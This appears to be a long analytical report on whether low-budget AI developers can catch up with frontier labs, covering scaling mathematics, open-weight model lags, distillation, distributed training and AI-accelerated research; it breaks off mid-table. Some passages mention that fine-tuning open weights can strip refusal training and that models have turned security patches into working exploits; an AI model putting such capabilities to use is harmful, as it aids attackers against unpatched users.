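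The researchers' evidence from real models is mixed. They first compared the best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. The gap between the cheap models and the best had narrowed remarkably. But a model that is cheap to use may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Few developers disclose their training compute, so the researchers had to use the number of parameters as a substitute. By that measure, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

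A growing gap might still fit the theory, because models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023 and their disadvantage should therefore peak around 2027. But the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores came in 2023–2024, earlier than the training model predicts. The researchers call the data inconclusive, and parameter count is a poor guide because developers now overtrain small models on purpose. The case for convergence therefore rests mainly on the mathematics, particularly the fact that loss has a floor.

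### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later the same MIT group, with two new members, showed how much the result owes to that floor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* asks which measures of performance have the property that a fixed budget eventually catches up. The answer covers any measure P(C) that changes smoothly with compute C and never gets worse as compute increases. Call the small builder's yearly growth in effective compute a and the leader's b, with b larger than a and both above 1. A measure is "meek" if

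P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for every such a and b and every starting amount C₀. Otherwise it is "mighty".

The first theorem states that every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both developers' compute grows forever, so both scores climb toward the same limit and the gap between them shrinks toward zero, no matter how much faster the leader's compute grows. The earlier result about loss follows because loss cannot go below its floor.

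The second theorem concerns measures without an upper limit. Provided their growth is reasonably regular, these are meek if and only if

P(C) ÷ log log C → 0

which means that P must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. To see where this odd boundary comes from, take logarithms of the two developers' compute. The leader has t × log b + log C₀ and the small builder t × log a + log C₀. These grow apart, but their ratio settles down to log b ÷ log a. A second logarithm turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. With the growth factors above, that difference is ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92), or about 0.66. So a measure that grows exactly like log log C leaves a permanent, constant gap, and only something slower lets the small builder catch up.

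| How performance grows with compute | Gap between leader and small builder |
|---|---|
| Toward an upper limit | Shrinks to zero |
| Without limit, but slower than log log C | Shrinks to zero |
| Like log log C | Settles at a constant |
| Like log C | Widens by the same amount every year |
| Like a positive power of C | Widens faster and faster |

Hardly anything grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.8 to 5.4 as C goes from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP. So in practice, a measure with no ceiling will nearly always favour the leader.

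In a third theorem, each developer's compute grows as a power of time rather than exponentially, for example as t⁵ for one and t² for the other. The classification stays the same, but convergence takes longer.

Whether small builders catch up therefore depends largely on the measure chosen. The choice matters more than it seems to, because the same model doing the same work can be described by either a bounded or an unbounded measure.

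### Success rates and the length of tasks

Suppose a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and a model fails at each step with probability ε. It completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the length of task it completes half the time is about

n = ln 2 ÷ ε

A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step finishes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time and a 69-step task half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent raises its success on the 10-step task only to 95 percent, but doubles the length of task it can finish half the time, to about 138 steps. Engineers who want to hand over a whole project will pay a lot for this improvement, even though those who hand over small jobs and check each one will barely notice it.

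METR's time horizon is a real measure of this second kind. It is the length of software task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a leader on METR's original trend, with a horizon that doubles every seven months, with a developer whose spending stays at the level of GPT-4's. The second developer moves along the same trend at about 55 percent of the speed. Its constants give these figures, which are illustrations rather than forecasts:

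| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Fixed budget's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Fixed budget's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, the two models are nearly equal on one-hour tasks, but the leader can take on tasks that are seven working years long, while the other can take on tasks of about a week and a half. The gap on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 percentage points about three and a half years after GPT-4 (roughly autumn 2026). On four-hour tasks, it peaks at 47 points about a year and a half later. The gap is therefore still growing on longer tasks when it starts to shrink on shorter ones.

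Measured time horizons are less exact than they look. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, because difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the problem affects early models more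 than current ones.

### Why halving the error is so expensive

How much compute does it take to halve an error rate? *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gets its answer from the scaling law. Let L be the part of the loss above the floor. A model gets a single token right with probability of about e^(−L), so it gets an answer of T tokens entirely right with probability e^(−LT), if one treats the tokens as independent. When LT is small, that is close to 1 − LT, which makes the error rate about LT. Halving the error then means halving L. Since L is proportional to C^(−α), compute has to rise by a factor of

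2^(1/α) ≈ 90

for a Chinchilla-like exponent of about 0.154. Cutting the error tenfold, from 1 percent to 0.1 percent for example, takes about three million times the compute. At the growth rates used for the loss table, the leader would halve its error every 1.7 years and the small builder every 3.3.

This explains how a leading builder can spend enormous sums on a gain that barely shows on an ordinary test. Raising a score from 99 to 99.5 percent may take 90 times the compute.

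The 90-fold increase in compute shouldn't be treated as a general requirement for progress. If it applied to the steps in METR's tasks, the time horizon would also double only once for every 90-fold rise in compute. But the horizon doubled in seven months, and the growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* imply that effective compute at the frontier rises only about fourfold in that time. The derivation starts from pre-training loss, which doesn't capture the gains from post-training and from letting models reason for longer. Those gains presumably account for much of the recent progress. Doublings that need less compute help small builders, but they help the builders with the most compute even more.

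### Beating a champion and beating each other

Chess and similar games give a second pair of measures, a player's strength and its chance of winning. Ratings usually follow the Elo system, which predicts the result of a match from the difference between two ratings. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that a rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's underlying strength. If ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute, with no built-in limit. A player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x ÷ (x + y), which cannot exceed 1.

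In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how compute affects the chance of winning at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks through self-play on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had them play hundreds of millions of matches. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

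We can use that rule to track two developers, assuming that their programs both start out as strong as a human champion, strength is proportional to effective compute, there are no draws, and compute grows as in the loss table.

| Years | Small builder beats champion | Leader beats champion | Leader beats small builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 93% | 78% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.5% | 93% |
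| 3 | 98% | 99.96% | 98% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.997% | 99.4% |

The two programs soon become indistinguishable when they play the champion, but the gap between them widens every year when they play each other. Something like the result against the champion has already happened in chess, where any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. Small builders have completely caught up in providing a strong opponent for someone playing at home, though they may never catch up in computer chess tournaments.

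In a small enough game, even playing strength can reach a ceiling. Jones's program stopped improving once it played perfectly, which took just under three hours of computing on a single consumer graphics card for a 9 × 9 board. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play, an increase that a small builder would gain from roughly a year and a half of progress. The leader therefore stays ahead for longer on larger boards, and real-world contests such as litigation or war seem more like very large boards than small ones.

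In contrast to the table, the best recent data on AI ratings show lower-ranked models catching up with the leader. The public website LM Arena asks people to choose the better of two models' answers and converts their votes into ratings. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent. The gaps for the 20th and 50th models fell by 61 and 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind the leader still wins about 36 percent of comparisons with it.

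The gap shrank even though ratings have no upper limit. One reason may be that the developers near the top of the list don't have fixed budgets, and many are large companies that also spend more each year. Another may be that voters who ask for a recipe or a short program can recognise a better answer only up to a point. Beyond it, their votes become random, however much stronger one model is. Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most in the categories where they trailed the best rival. For each 10 points of extra deficit, they gained about 5 points more with their next model. All this is good evidence that well-funded developers can catch up in conversation, but it is little evidence of whether someone with $1 million could.

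### If leaders keep their methods secret

Both papers from the MIT group assume that better algorithms reach everyone at once, which clearly overstates small builders' access to them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

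The loss formula shows how much such secrecy could matter. In an extreme case, the small builder gets better hardware but no better algorithms, so its effective compute grows only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's still grows 14-fold. The gap then peaks at 0.55 after 5.8 years, instead of at 0.20 after 3.3 years. After twenty years it is still 0.30, larger than the original peak. The theorem still holds, because any steady improvement eventually brings a bounded score to its limit, but convergence is now too slow to be of much use to a regulator or an investor.

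Reality is probably between the two cases, since employees change jobs and researchers rediscover one another's ideas. Methods that work better at larger scale also add to the leader's growth rate, so small builders take longer to catch up, but the same measures still converge.

### If human text is no longer the target

Models converge on the floor in the loss formula because they are all learning to imitate the same thing, human writing. But developers increasingly train models with rewards for solving problems, and on text that other models have written. A model trained that way can learn things that no human text contains, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result applies to such models.

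Even on human text, two models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Very few tokens in ordinary text are answers to sums, so a model that can't do arithmetic has only a slightly higher average loss than one that can, but it is useless for accounting.

The first theorem holds for a test with a fixed set of questions, whatever the training method, because the score can't exceed 100 percent. Training with rewards matters for open-ended tasks beyond the test, where nobody has shown that performance has a floor or a ceiling to converge on.

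### If the leader's spending stops growing

The leader in the loss table spends $1,000 in the first year, $336 million after ten years and $113 trillion after twenty, which is about the size of the world economy. Spending can't grow 3.57-fold a year for that long, so the scenario in the final row won't happen.

A slowdown would help small builders, but not on every measure. Suppose the leader's budget levels off at 100 times the small builder's, and neither budget grows after that. Their compute then grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays at 100. On a measure with an upper limit, they still converge. On a measure that grows with the logarithm of compute, such as a chess rating, the gap stays constant instead of widening. If task length grows as a power of compute, the leader's remains a fixed multiple of the small builder's, so the difference in hours keeps growing.

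Spending may level off if customers pay mainly for capabilities that have a ceiling, because a developer that outspends everyone would then gain only a temporary advantage and have less reason to keep spending. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* therefore treats revenue from AI as an especially important measure of capability. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to justify the investment.

### When only rank matters

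In some activities, the reward depends entirely on being better than somebody else. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. Two models that score 99.98 and 99.97 percent have practically converged, but the first still gets the whole contract. The theorems don't cover this case because they deal with measures of one model's performance, while rank depends on the performance of every model. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead in such fields, including algorithmic trading, law and entertainment, even when their advantage is slight.

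Luck weakens this effect. The slightly better of two legal models won't win nearly every case, because the facts, the judge and the client also matter, whereas the faster of two trading programs may win nearly every race for the same bargain. As a difference in skill becomes small compared with the other factors that decide the result, the follower's chances approach the leader's.

Negotiation between AI agents is one of the few areas with direct evidence of how much people lose by using a weaker model. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) had models bargain with each other in simple games. In a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took far more than an even share from GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated shopping, found much smaller losses. Buyers with weaker agents paid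 roughly 2 percent more than they would have with an agent as strong as the seller's, a difference that matters most on large purchases such as a house.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses a remedy in which agents get credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability, much as boxers fight within a weight class. This could protect shoppers, but it's hard to see how anyone would impose it on hostile armies or hedge funds.

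### Which capabilities small builders will reach

Premise 3 holds for tasks where a certain level of capability is enough. If a model can already transcribe speech, translate a letter or pass an exam well enough for the user's purpose, a small builder will eventually make one that can too, and the user will not care that a better one exists.

Some dangerous capabilities are also of this kind, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* lists reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through the key steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. Some dangerous capabilities may be within reach even before frontier models become cheap. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein-structure program AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which Gundlach and colleagues assume $1,000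 will buy. Similar specialised tools could help someone design a weapon.

The premise helps small builders much less where more performance is always worth having, or where an opponent is also improving. A company limited to handing one-week projects to a machine can't catch up with one that can hand over a seven-year project just by waiting a little, because the leading company will have advanced further by then.

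Many activities include both kinds of capability. In computer security, finding a known type of flaw in an unprotected system only requires reaching a threshold, so many people will be able to do it. Attacking thousands of targets at once, or breaking into a network whose defenders use the best available model, is a contest in which the largest developers and their customers keep an advantage. A small builder in 2031 may therefore be able to do everything the best attacker of 2026 could do, but succeed only against targets that haven't improved their defences since.

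## Using a powerful model without training one

Most people who want a powerful model don't need to train one. They can pay a company to run its model, or download a published model that is some months behind the best. Premise 3 of the reply is about building systems, so it leaves out these routes, although far more people already get access to AI capabilities through them than through training. Both routes are less secure than they look, because they depend on somebody who can afford a large training run.

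### Four kinds of access

"Access to AI" can mean using a model through a company's service, running a published model, adapting a published model, or training a new one.

| Ability | Rough cost | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model through a service | From nothing to tens of dollars for a hard task | The company that runs the service |
| Running an open-weight model | $2,500 for a small one, about $500,000 in chips for one of the largest | Nobody, once the user has a copy and the chips |
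| Adapting an open-weight model | A few thousand dollars for a modest change | Nobody, once the user has a copy and the chips |
| Training a new frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and governments, until training ends |

An AI service is cheap because many customers share the machines. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 for each hacking task it reliably solved. But the company behind a service can raise the price, retire the model or refuse a customer, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in every country.

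Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of memory. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the user needs at least 14 of them. At $34,000 each, the price of Nvidia's leading chip in 2022, they would cost $476,000. Most users would instead pay a hosting company. They would then depend on a service again, but less heavily, because they could move the same model to another host.

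Adapting a model means training it a little further on chosen examples. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 4 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 530 hours on one H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $3 an hour, this costs roughly $1,600. The same method can remove safeguards. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

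Having a model's weights doesn't give anyone the means to make the next model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Some public projects release more. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the data and training code along with the weights.

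### How far behind published models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as the best open one is now. The pseudonymous scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. It is a forecast, and it can be much longer if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did.

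In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average backward-looking gap at three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The same method gave four months for January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index on many random samples of the scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples.

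That test resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central score, the gap grew to six months. The average difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The most recent general measurement is more favourable to open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on December 3 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in Beijing, was 93 days behind the frontier. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier. This gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model or a closer match is found among past frontier models, so release-day figures are flattering. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days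 behind.

Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the difference in ability grows. Using METR's data on task length, Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The length of tasks that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model could. If closed models' task length doubled every three months instead, the same delay would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. Mozilla also found that open models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both measured rates continued, open models would catch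 up in about eleven months, but followers often improve quickly while they copy a new method and then slow down.

Other tests mostly show longer delays. In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its computer security estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

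| What the test measured | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability, CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Computer security, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Task length, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | 7 months |
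| Computer security, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |

These figures are for the best published models, which are far too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on a difficult science test in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 percent in July 2025. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

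### Why the practical gap may be larger

A developer that is behind has a strong reason to train for the public benchmarks that everyone looks at, and it can easily build practice tasks that closely resemble them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones that developers can't see. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

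Part of the extra gap in the private results may come from poor hosting. To keep their questions secret, testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies rather than the developer's own service, and some of these companies run the models badly. A customer who had to use the same host would still get the worse performance.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis make the best case that the gap between open and closed models is closing, and then explain why they don't fully trust it. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview at reasoning, and Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 at agent work.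 They conclude that the time halves with each era.

The result comes from only three eras and depends on which model counts as the start of each era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same agent tests, and open models took six months to match it. The method also measures how quickly followers reach the level that started an era, and by then the leaders have usually improved further.

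The cheaper Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on these tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work, even after seeing the results. They credit Anthropic for the software around the model and say benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Their preference reflects only one firm's experience.

Kimi K3 shows how uneven a highly ranked model can be. It was near the top of several general rankings in July 2026, but it trailed the strongest models in security tests by the British and American governments. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of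 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that on three new simulated networks it performed as well as a closed model released in June. Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months after the closed model's release.

The comparison with closed models can understate how useful open models are to an attacker, though. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, while Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The best model a criminal can use may therefore be an open one that ranks well below the leader. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the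 fixes.

The gap also matters little for routine work. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of business requests. This makes sense for tasks where, past a certain point, a better model adds little. But the savings vary widely. On AISI's network attack test, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse.

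### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Followers stay this close partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Usually, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The original technique also copied the probability the stronger model gave to every possible next token, but commercial services normally return only the text. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

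The benefit can be very large on a narrow skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
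| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics but lost more than half on the harder tests. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not by ten. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, so distillation could narrow the gap without closing it.

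In 2026 distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, a week after Kimi K3 appeared.

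In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little at most, and credits Moonshot with competent work on data, algorithms and scale. The weak security results in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* lend some support to the accusation, since a copied model might do well on common tasks and badly on unusual ones. But a model tuned for popular benchmarks would show the same pattern without any copying.

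The dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to about June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Five weeks is enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but pre-training a large model takes longer. Moonshot could have used earlier versions of Claude for longer, as Anthropic's February accusation implies.

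A follower that only imitates can't lead, because it learns of each new ability after the leader has released it. If it needs one month to collect answers from the leader's model and three to train on them, it is at least four months behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, and at that pace the leader would have released two more models by then. The leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best models to itself.

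However, most serious followers do more than imitate, and a student model can outperform its teacher on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the teacher solves a problem on 30 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts produce at least one correct solution 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A student trained only on the correct solutions may then succeed more often than the teacher does in one try. To improve much further, the student has to learn by trial and error, which takes compute of its own.

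Distillation could therefore bring a follower close enough to overtake the leader with an invention of its own. Epoch AI doubts this will happen often. Testing most inventions takes many experiments, which favours developers with more compute, and the leaders can adopt anything a follower publishes.

### Training across many small sites

People without a large data centre might instead combine many small ones, but communication between them is an obstacle. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on a different part of the batch, and all the groups then average their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at four bytes each, each exchange is about 40 gigabytes. This is quick inside a data centre but takes 320 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each step takes 20 seconds of computing, the chips spend 94 percent of their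 time waiting.

The remedy is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had each site train its own copy of a model for hundreds of steps, then averaged the changes across sites and resumed training from the result. This works because copies that start from the same point and learn from similar text tend to change in similar ways. With eight sites and 500 steps between exchanges, the method performed as well as ordinary training, though on models with at most 400 million parameters. In the example above, 500 steps take 10,000 seconds, so a 320-second exchange wastes only about 3 percent of the time.

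The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train *INTELLECT-1* (2024), a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens at up to 14 sites on three continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called it the largest run of its kind at the time.

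Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about twelve times as much, and guesses 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about a thousand times as much. So the method works at scales well beyond laboratory experiments, but nobody has yet used it to build a model near the frontier.

Spreading the work out also doesn't reduce it. If each gaming chip managed 6 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, volunteers would need nearly a million of them running continuously for 100 days to repeat a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips would be worth about $2.4 billion. With methods like DiLoCo, each site must also hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. A typical INTELLECT-1 site was a server with eight H100s.

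Training across sites therefore affects where a developer can locate its compute much more than how much it needs. It could help a group of universities that each own a few servers, or a company that can't get enough electricity in one place. It also helps the largest developers, who can link their already enormous data centres.

Trial-and-error training is better suited to hardware spread across many sites, because most of the work is attempting problems. Each site can do that alone, send back its attempts as text, and occasionally download new parameters. Prime Intellect trained *INTELLECT-2* (2025) this way, but started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already paid to train.

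### Who could stop publishing

The open-weight models nearest the frontier come from a few well-funded companies, most of them Chinese. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that this is recent, since the leading open models were once nearly always Meta's. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own service. It planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually".

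Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of publishing less. Governments could also restrict open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

If every developer near the frontier stopped publishing models, existing copies would still work, and people could go on adapting them. But on Mozilla's figures, their lag behind the frontier would grow from 4.4 months to 16.4 after a year, and the leader's advantage in task length would grow from 1.74-fold to about eightfold. Adaptation could close some of this gap, but somebody would have to pay for a new training run to close the rest.

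A halt by Chinese companies alone would do less damage as long as Amazon keeps publishing. Users would at first lose about three months of progress, the gap between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would then depend on one or two American companies, which could also stop publishing.

China's government moved toward controlling such releases on October 16, 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain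 freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the proposal. The exemption also protects models that people abroad have already downloaded. But a new model isn't public yet, and officials can delay or refuse even a simplified licence. If the final rules resemble the draft, Beijing could gain a say over at least some of the models that developers elsewhere plan to build on.

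## Whether a temporary lead can be made permanent

Developers who are behind rely on chips getting cheaper and on somebody publishing good models. The leading companies may be able to stay ahead anyway by using AI systems for AI research while hardware is scarce, keeping the results to themselves, and signing contracts that reserve chips for years. Costs could then fall for everyone, as predicted in the reply, without many new developers being able to enter the field.

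A handful of companies could hold a lasting lead over everyone else even if they kept overtaking one another. That would satisfy a regulator who hopes to deal with only a few firms.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI researchers. They run on chips, so a company with more chips has, in effect, a larger research staff. If a larger staff finds better methods sooner, and those methods make every chip more productive, including at research, then the company with the most compute improves fastest and its lead keeps growing.

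The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development is METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining performance data on released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

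The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public has several plausible interpretations. Still, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

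All the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. But the main evidence for the new forecast from the group, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so it adds little independent support to METR's finding.

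Faster research lengthens the leader's lead only if something stops the follower from speeding up as much. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's pace doubles. If the follower's pace also doubles once its models are as good as the leader's were at that point, it stays four months behind, though each of those months now contains twice as much progress.

| What the follower does on reaching the same ability | Gap after a year, in months of progress at the old pace | Time to reach the leader's current level |
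|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace | 8 | 4 months |
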